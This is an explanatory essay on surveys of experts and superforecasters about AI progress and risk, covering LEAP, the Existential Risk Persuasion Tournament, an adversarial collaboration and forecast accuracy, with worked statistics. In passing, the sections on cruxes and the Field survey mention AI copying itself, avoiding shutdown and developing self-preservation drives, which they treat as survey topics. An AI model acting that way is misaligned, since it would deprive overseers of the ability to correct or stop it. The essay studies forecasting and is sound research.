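The two groups differ by 20 points and one has twice its proper share of the sample, but correcting for this changes the average by only 2.8 points. The correction equals the excess share (14 points) multiplied by the gap between the groups, so the groups would have to differ by about 71 points to move the average by ten.

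Reweighting changed LEAP's results very little. The typical effect on a group's median forecast was zero, and the largest effect in the first three surveys was 0.38 standard deviations of the individual forecasts. This is reassuring about the characteristics that Murphy and colleagues measured.

The weights for lab staff are larger. Each lab employee counts as 18 ÷ 8 = 2.25 people, and everyone else as 82 ÷ 92 = 0.89. If working at a lab were unrelated to having ties to effective altruism, a lab employee without such ties would count about six times as much as an academic with them (2.25 × 1.19 against 0.89 × 0.50). A few unusual answers from a small, heavily weighted group can shift the result.

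### What reweighting cannot repair

Raking assumes that the people who answered resemble those of the same age, job and so on who didn't. Nobody can check this from the answers alone. At 8% of the panel, lab staff would number fewer than thirty, and they represent colleagues who may have been too busy, cautious or uninterested to join. Several panelists also skip questions on which they have inside information, so LEAP loses some answers from the people who know most.

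A more basic limit is that raking makes the sample match the frame, even if the frame is odd. Members of the Greek association were 46% of the people Müller and Bostrom invited. Reweighting that survey to match its invitations would have removed the excess influence of the AGI conferences, but it would have given nearly half the weight to AI researchers in one small country. The adjustment would have been statistically correct, but few people would want the result.

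LEAP's frame is much better suited to its purpose, but it still reflects choices that other organisers might have made differently. Its target population is 60% North American, 23% European and 14% Asian. None of its four communities is specifically for neuroscientists or historians, though Karnofsky lists both fields as relevant. LEAP weights the communities equally, although industry staff made up 36% of the people invited and policy specialists 16%. Murphy and colleagues are open about these choices and claim only that the weighted answers represent the frame they specified.

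The choice matters most when groups inside and outside the frame hold different views. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee found that forecasts depended on which conference people had attended, and that those at a conference on human-level AI expected it sooner. A survey of only that conference would have reported earlier dates, and reweighting its attendees could not have recovered the views of people at the other two. LEAP's four communities gave similar forecasts, so their relative weights made little difference to its first results, but communities it didn't invite might have answered differently.

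Even choosing which characteristics to correct involves a view of expertise. LEAP deliberately defines ties to effective altruism broadly, including anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or global catastrophic risks, whatever they think of the movement. Halving this group's weight is sensible if they joined the panel in large numbers because they already held strong opinions. But the group probably also includes many of the people who know the arguments about advanced AI best. A policymaker who cares mainly about that kind of expertise might give them more weight than the frame does.

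### When the panel is also the judge

Some of LEAP's questions have no outside source that could settle them, so the panel will decide the answers. The choice of members therefore affects both the forecasts and the answers they are later judged against.

In its first survey, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, in scenarios much like those Karger and colleagues used. It then asked what percentage of its panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. Murphy and colleagues, who published the results in November 2025, wrote that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance of being the closest match.

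Critics soon pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Let *p* be a forecaster's probability that rapid progress really will be the best match, *a* the share of panelists who would then choose it, and *b* the share who would choose it anyway if it were not. The share of votes to expect is

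*s* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

Suppose one forecaster thinks rapid progress is 20% likely, and expects 80% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. This forecaster should answer 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 10 = 24%. Another is certain that progress will be moderate, but still expects 24% of the panel to call it rapid. Both give the same answer, although only the first thinks rapid progress is possible.

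The vote share equals the probability if the whole panel is sure to recognise the right scenario, or if its mistakes cancel out. Otherwise, an answer of 23% could imply many different probabilities. If 80% of the panel would recognise rapid progress and nobody would report it when it hadn't happened, the implied probability is 29%. If 90% would recognise it but 20% would also report it when it hadn't happened, the implied probability is 4%.

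By early December the institute had corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording matches the question, but some respondents may have answered a different one. The scenarios take up more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted to answering with an ordinary probability. Nobody knows how many others did the same, so the 23% is hard to interpret under either the old wording or the new.

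Another complaint was that the institute's original summary of the results had left out the words "best match", which made 23% sound like the chance that everything in the rapid scenario would come true. The critics also thought that the slow scenario already assumed a great deal of progress, with AI doing half of all day-long freelance programming jobs, and that offering nothing slower might lead people to expect too much. One of the researchers behind LEAP replied that "best match" covers outcomes beyond either end of the scale, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. If people disagree that much about the present, they may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true.

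That disagreement is also the best argument for letting a panel decide, because without an agreed judge nobody could score the forecasts or pay people for accuracy. Asking about the group's verdict also stops a stubborn panelist from declaring their own view correct. Another of the institute's researchers replied that the problem did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. One of the critics called this a fair point and noted that the dispute concerned only one of 18 questions. But few of the other questions helped readers who wanted a general forecast of AI progress. The simplest remedy is to ask respondents both how likely they think each scenario is and how they think the panel will vote, and to score only the second answer.

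The result of a panel vote can also depend on how the votes are weighted, a weakness that better wording can't remove. LEAP's question about AGI depends on whether more than half of the panelists agree that it exists. If 66% of the computer scientists and industry staff said that AGI had arrived, but only 35% of the economists and policy specialists agreed, the total would be 50.5% with the four communities weighted equally and 48.9% with one vote for each of the 339 experts. AGI would therefore count as existing under the first method but not the second.

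## How much experts disagree, and over what

The choice of whom to survey matters only if different people give different answers. LEAP makes this easy to check because its computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists answer the same questions at the same time. In the first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the four groups. The gaps between their median forecasts were small and rarely statistically significant.

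This doesn't prove that the communities think alike. The panel has 76 computer scientists and 68 economists, so a difference between their average forecasts has to exceed about a third of a standard deviation before it counts as significant at the usual 5% level:

1.96 × √(1/76 + 1/68) ≈ 0.33

Smaller differences could go unnoticed. But even a difference of that size would be small compared with the disagreement inside each community.

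### Disagreement between individuals

LEAP asked experts what share of 2040 revenue from recently approved American drugs will come from drugs discovered with AI. A quarter of the experts expected more than half, and another quarter expected less than 10%.

Murphy and colleagues pooled the experts' ranges and split the variance into each expert's own uncertainty and disagreement between their central forecasts. Across all the questions that asked for a range, uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement for 51%. In the economists' growth forecasts for 2050, disagreement accounted for only about a fifth.

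A single expert's range will therefore usually be too narrow. If individual uncertainty is 49% of the variance, a typical expert's standard deviation is about 0.7 times the whole panel's (√0.49), so a range ten years wide would have to be about fourteen years wide to account for disagreement among experts. Consulting a second expert helps, but the four communities differ so little that it may not matter much which one that expert comes from.

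Forecasts differ more between experts and the public than between kinds of expert. The median expert expected generative AI to assist 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%.

### Experts and superforecasters in 2026

In 2025, LEAP's superforecasters mostly agreed with its experts but expected slightly less progress. By spring 2026 they expected some milestones sooner than the experts did. The table gives median forecasts from two surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, with a dash where it did not publish a figure for the public:

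| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI before 2100 | 80% | 80% | – |
| Year of AGI, if it arrives by then | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| Year AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The institute also repeated a question from summer 2025 about how much AI will affect society by 2040. Respondents answered on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between the groups.

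After the same nine months of AI news, about 15% of these experts and superforecasters raised their forecast by more than one level, while 11% lowered it by more than one.

Forecasts of catastrophe depend heavily on how fast people expect AI to improve. In its survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid.

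Suppose two experts accept both figures and, for simplicity, ignore the moderate scenario. One thinks rapid progress is 80% likely and the other 10%. Their overall estimates are then 8.4% (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2) and 2.8% (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2), which differ by a factor of three even though the experts disagree only about speed. With these figures, disagreement about speed can produce at most a fivefold gap, but some published estimates of AI risk differ by much more.

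### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Experts and superforecasters were much further apart in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks, climate change or existential risk in general. Each specialist group was therefore small. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, recalled in an interview that the tournament had only about ten nuclear experts (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

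The 59 questions, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), all related to long-run existential risks. Participants answered them in four stages:

1. They made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, which debated the questions again.
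4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could make final changes.

Participants also explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words in all. Because the organisers could not pay people in 2022 for being right about extinction by 2100, they offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

The table shows the median chances by 2100. A catastrophe means that at least 10% of the world's population dies within five years.

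| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | Almost the same |

The expert figures for each cause of extinction come from specialists in that subject, where there were any. The two groups agreed about asteroids, so the experts were not gloomier about every risk. Both groups could base their asteroid estimates on a long record of impacts, but there is no record of AI or nuclear war causing extinction.

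The groups differed most about AI in percentage points, but their estimates differed by a factor of about eight for AI and seven for nuclear war, so AI was less unusual than the percentage-point gap suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) also reported that people who gave higher estimates for AI tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. This pattern might reflect a general view about how easily civilisation could collapse, and is unlikely to be explained by knowledge of machine learning.

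### Why so few people changed their minds

The participants debated for about four months and could earn money for persuading others, but they hardly changed their views. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think this would be puzzling if people were weighing the evidence methodically. They think it makes more sense if people were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, with little risk that the outcome would soon embarrass them. In support, they report that people very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried the others were.

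Some participants gave more ordinary explanations in replies to the institute's announcement. One doubted that comment threads suited such complex topics and had wanted to set up calls instead. Another spent about 90 minutes on one pandemic forecast, waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten the details. About half the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which meant that many of the people best able to defend the higher estimates had left.

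Recruitment may also explain part of the gap, since about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But recruitment probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In the much broader 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate for extinction or a similar disaster, with no time limit, was 5%, which is closer to the experts' 3% than to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

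The XPT is easier to reconcile with LEAP than it appears from the headline figures. The XPT's most and least worried participants agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run questions, and most of LEAP's questions also concern measurable events in the next few years. So whether one asks experts or superforecasters matters little for forecasts of AI progress by 2030 but a great deal for estimates of extinction by 2100.

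### A closer look at one disagreement

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject, AI. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and gave them eight weeks to work out together why they disagreed, a method researchers call adversarial collaboration. The institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

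The main question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. "Existential catastrophe" meant either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
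| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| At least one of several severe harms from AI in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% doesn't measure how much experts usually disagree. The concerned group were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other people in effective altruism. Of the eleven sceptics, nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

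The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the gap. Even the small shift in the concerned group's estimate was partly due to events outside the project. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates cited growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

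The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would greatly change their estimates. Most of the cruxes had to resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics thought such a finding only about 1% likely, but it would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group would worry less without such a finding, because years of further progress would have passed without these abilities appearing.

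Even so, the institute calculated that this question would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. One reason is that people who reason consistently can't expect new evidence to push them in a particular direction. The institute gives the example of a worried person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a certain event is 20% likely. If it happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if not, it will rise to 29.7%. The average is the same as before:

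0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If a sceptic agrees that the event is 20% likely, the sceptic's average estimate won't change either, so the average gap between the two estimates will stay the same. A question can be expected to bring two people closer together only if they disagree about its answer. Such questions are hard to find when people agree about most of what will happen by 2030.

Different evidence would also change each side's views. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects were weak cruxes for both. But both would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. The institute thinks this is probably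 because people expect peers they trust to have good reasons for changing their minds.

The underlying disagreement was about how the world works. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the fact that humans have driven many less intelligent species to extinction.

The gap nearly disappears over a thousand years, which suggests that the groups disagree more about when AI will do great harm than about whether it will. But the last row of the table, which covers this longer period, also counts milder outcomes: AI halving the human population, or leaving people with very low well-being. The results don't show how much of the agreement comes from the extra time and how much from including these outcomes.

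### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

If the people who dismiss AI risk have never encountered the main arguments for it, their disagreement is weak evidence about how strong those arguments are. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this possibility by surveying 111 people with experience in machine learning. About 10% of those invited responded. Most invitations went to NeurIPS authors, but most of the AI safety researchers who responded came from a fellowship that also funded the study.

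Field found two clusters of belief. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others exaggerate the risks. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

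| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
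| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers stand out, but there were very few of them. Field reports that they made up 9.3% of respondents, which would be eight people if the total was 86, a figure consistent with the percentages for the different careers. Every average in their column is a whole number of sevenths (1.86 is 13 ÷ 7, for example), so apparently only seven of them rated the statements. If one of the seven changed a rating by two points, the average for that statement would move by 0.29.

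The clusters are also less distinct than their names suggest. If 77% think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% think the risks are overstated, at least 20% must hold both views (77 + 43 − 100). The two views are compatible, because someone can take a risk seriously and still think that others exaggerate it.

Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. Instrumental convergence, for example, is the tendency of intelligent systems to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their main goal. The table shows how many people had never heard of a concept or had only heard of it:

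| Concept | All experts | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than people) | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 70% |
| Logistic regression (a basic statistical method) | 2% | 0% |
| Markov random fields (a specialised statistical model) | 41% | 44% |

According to the abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but that figure is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Not knowing a specialised term is also normal, as the figures for Markov random fields show. And people can know an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop self-preservation drives, though most knew little or nothing about the term "instrumental convergence", which names the argument behind that belief.

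Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variance in answers.

The seven safety researchers could explain most of it. They were about 8% of the sample, and their average answer on whether the risks are overstated was 1.43 standard deviations below everyone else's. Suppose that they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with the concept, and that familiarity and worry were unrelated among everyone else. The correlation would still be

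−(0.08 × 0.92 × 1.5 × 1.43) ≈ −0.16

The 1.5 is a guess, but a reasonable one for people who work on the subject. They may have been worried before they chose safety work, and learned the vocabulary afterwards. The correlation among academics alone would be a better test.

The survey also included an experiment in which each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random: warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Participants also read for only five minutes, which is far less time than it takes to know a field.

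Other evidence counts more heavily against Field's explanation. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on it and barely changed their views, although people who had already rejected the arguments may be unusually hard to convince. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers who had thought little about the subject gave the same median risk as everyone else. Familiarity may increase worry a little, but who chooses to study AI safety probably explains more of the pattern.

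### How much the wording matters

Forecasts can differ far more between wordings of a question than between groups of forecasters. On LEAP's question about AGI, experts and superforecasters gave median years only three years apart. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the forecast dates for automating every task and for automating every occupation were 69 years apart.

Other surveys found the same gap. In 2022 it was even larger, with 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey in the series, also found much later dates for full automation than for tasks. Respondents gave full automation a 50% chance within 122 years, but a 10% chance within 20.

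Many surveys also use different standards for what machines must be able to do. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues asked when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. Grace and colleagues required machines to outperform people at every task. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The same person could consistently give a different date for each of these milestones.

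The format people answer in can also affect their estimates. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds of one in some number and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was one in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. The examples may have influenced people as much as the change to odds. An institute employee, commenting on its announcement, expected a smaller effect on the XPT's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But an effect a thousand times smaller would still change answers by a factor of 750, far more than the eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters on AI extinction.

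Forecasters sometimes disagree because they count different events when answering the same question. In LEAP's survey of catastrophic risks, some argued that AI will be so involved in everything that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated risks that do not come from AI as separate. Forecasters in these two groups could expect the same wars and pandemics and still disagree about how much of the risk comes from AI.

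### When disagreement shows that nobody knows

If two people give different dates because they have different events in mind, their disagreement isn't evidence that either is ignorant. The easiest way to check whether they mean different events is to give both the same definition and ask again. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain much of the apparent disagreement about AGI, but not all of it. People with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still often reach very different conclusions.

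Disagreement is more informative when both sides use the same definition. Suppose one person gives a 20% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events, and another gives each of them 0.12%. If the first is well calibrated, about 20 will happen, and if the second is, probably none will. They can't both be right, so at least one of them has misplaced confidence. The adversarial collaboration comes close to this, since both sides used the same definition and had discussed the same evidence for weeks. If the evidence clearly favoured one side, the other should have changed its forecasts more.

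Disagreement among experts is good evidence that the known arguments don't settle the question, but it doesn't show that every answer is equally bad. One side may be nearly right but unable to prove it, or the other may be too stubborn to notice. Outsiders can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

People can also agree on a question without knowing the answer. Even assuming AGI arrives this century, the median expert in LEAP gave only a 50% chance that it will come between 2039 and 2065. Experts and superforecasters have similar medians, but this is weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate, because superforecasters can read what experts have published.

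## Which groups have forecast AI progress more accurately

Some of the shorter-run questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) now have answers. On the AI questions, domain experts were less wrong than superforecasters, but both groups expected far too little progress. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

### The XPT's AI questions

Of the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, four about AI had results that surprised both groups. The table, with figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability that each group gave to what AI systems went on to achieve:

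| Test | Subject | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-medal performance, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each column is treated as one person's answers to four yes-or-no questions, the average Brier score is 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters, where lower is better. The experts did better than the superforecasters, but both groups did far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

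### Why the groups tied overall

Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The superforecasters' poor results on AI had little effect on their overall score. On the figures above, they lost about 0.24 points more than the experts on each of the four AI questions, which adds only about 0.025 to their average loss over all 38 questions. They could offset that by doing slightly better on the other 34.

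Climate technology was one subject where superforecasters did better than experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

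In all these cases the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI, which moved quickly, and less accurate on climate technology, which did not. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own subject, and superforecasters may tend to expect slow change. If so, which group is more accurate on a new question will depend mainly on how fast the technology moves. But the AI and climate experts were different people, and two subjects are too few to establish a general tendency.

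Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. This is weak evidence that the forecasters lacked skill, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. If an event has a 2% chance of happening, a forecaster who correctly says 2% has an expected Brier score of 0.0196, while an algorithm that always says 0% has one of 0.0200 (lower is better). A set of 38 questions is too small to detect that difference. The algorithms were also not especially good at predicting AI progress. A prediction of no change in the MATH score, for example, would have been badly wrong.

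Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile, so experts and superforecasters do know something that laypeople don't. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, an improvement more than five times the gap between experts and superforecasters. Even so, the medians were no more accurate than the algorithm that continued the trend.

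### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The tournament's organisers had hoped short-run results would help show whose estimates of existential risk to trust. They divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared each quarter's estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

So the accuracy scores give no reason to prefer the experts' higher estimates of AI risk to the superforecasters' lower ones, or the reverse. They don't show that the two estimates are equally good, and they don't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-run questions either. A person's score on 38 questions is partly luck, and luck hides real relationships:

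observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects skill)

If skill explained a quarter of the variation, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.15. With 169 participants, chance can produce correlations of about that size in either direction (1.96 ÷ √169 ≈ 0.15), so the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

Most of the 38 questions also had little to do with AI. Correctly forecasting the price of hydrogen is weak evidence that a participant understands whether AI could escape human control. A comparison using only the AI questions would be more relevant, but there were very few of them.

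### An earlier contest on the same tests

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on several AI benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, on 30 June of each of the next four years. The forecasters predicted a MATH score of about 13% for the first deadline, in 2022, but the actual score was about 50%.

Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for 2023. As Steinhardt (2023) reported in *AI forecasting two years in*, the true results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so neither was a surprise. He ranked the forecasters as follows:

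1. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, and Steinhardt himself, about equal
2. the XPT's AI experts
3. the XPT's superforecasters
4. Hypermind

This ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on two tests and Steinhardt, who drew it up, was one of the forecasters ranked. The XPT had asked about 2024 rather than 2023, so he had to use Metaculus's latest forecast for 2024 instead of the actual result. A result should exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's 95th percentile 5% of the time, but Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'.

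Some of the experts' advantage may have come from following the news. In July 2022, Minerva raised the best MATH score from 7% to 50%. Around the same time, in the tournament's opening stage, the superforecasters' 95th-percentile forecast for 2024 was only 55%. Steinhardt thought they had missed the Minerva result, perhaps because they ran out of time, and that the experts might have done better just because they had heard about it. In Goldman's terms, this is knowledge of a secondary question, and superforecasters can acquire it by reading.

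Effort also affects accuracy. The experts Steinhardt had talked to informally a year earlier had underestimated progress even more than Hypermind's forecasters did. He suspected that specialists forecast better when they have to write down numbers and can earn money for being right. Sarma and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the contest's second year, while superforecasters were still too pessimistic about benchmarks.

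Contests can also miss forecasts from their best-informed participants. One participant in both Hypermind and the XPT wrote in a comment that he skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. He also recalled that Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may explain some of their overconfidence.

Metaculus gives more weight to users who have been accurate before, which may explain some of its success. But AI seems to be one of its harder subjects. According to figures Alexander quotes in *Through a Glass Darkly*, Metaculus forecasts beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by 1.25 points across 1,373 questions, but by only 0.88 points on the 56 about AI.

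### AI researchers in 2016 and 2022

AI Impacts' surveys of researchers provide a longer record. In its 2016 survey, 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. Alexander checked the answers about seven years later and found no consistent bias, since the researchers were too early on six milestones and too late on six. Their median date for the history essay, 2023, was exactly right. The only result outside their 90% intervals was that AI had not yet beaten the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*.

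AI Impacts repeated the questions in summer 2022 with a mostly new group of researchers, and this time the forecasts were much too late. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT reached five milestones that they had expected to take between four and ten years. They also predicted that AI would not play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, although it had beaten a former champion in 2019.

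AI researchers probably did not understand their field much less well in 2022 than in 2016. Alexander's explanation is that many of them gave a number of years that sounded reasonable, such as six for something moderately hard, instead of working out a date. The typical forecast date moved three years later in the six years between the surveys. It would not have moved if researchers had kept to their original dates, and it would have moved six years if they had kept giving the same number of years. If he is right, the 2016 researchers' apparent accuracy was partly luck, because AI happened to reach the moderately hard milestones about when they had guessed.

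The researchers' good score also depends on when Alexander checked their forecasts. The 2016 group expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066, and the 2022 group expected this in 2037. Neither date looked wrong in 2023. By late 2026, AI had contributed to proofs far beyond that standard, so the 2016 group's date was about forty years too late.

### LEAP's forecasts against events

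No one appears to have published scores for LEAP's groups like those for the XPT's. Comparing some of the panel's median forecasts with what happened gives a rough idea of its accuracy so far.

In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, by 2040. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude, of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software checked every step, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

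A 60% forecast for an event that happens is reasonably good, with a Brier score of 0.16. The timing was much more surprising. Someone who gives an event a 60% chance over fifteen years, and assumes the same chance each year until it happens, gives it only about a 9% chance of happening in the first year and a half (1 − 0.4^0.1).

The median expert expected the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to reach 75% by 2030. The best score was about 41% at the end of 2025. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, the hardest part. The 41% is for the original, easier problems, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. But a system that can solve nearly all of the hardest problems can almost certainly solve three-quarters of the easier ones, so AI seems to have passed the forecast level on any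 tier about four years early.

Experts have also underestimated AI progress in programming. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

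A reader of that article pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. Four earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, but the earlier models had already solved three of those. AI's overall ability had therefore improved less than the jump in the top score suggests. The forecasters were still wrong, though, because the top score was what they had predicted.

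LEAP's panel also predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted. That was above the public's forecast and within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

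All three medians were probably too low, but it may be impossible to say by how much. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that such abilities were also getting harder to measure.

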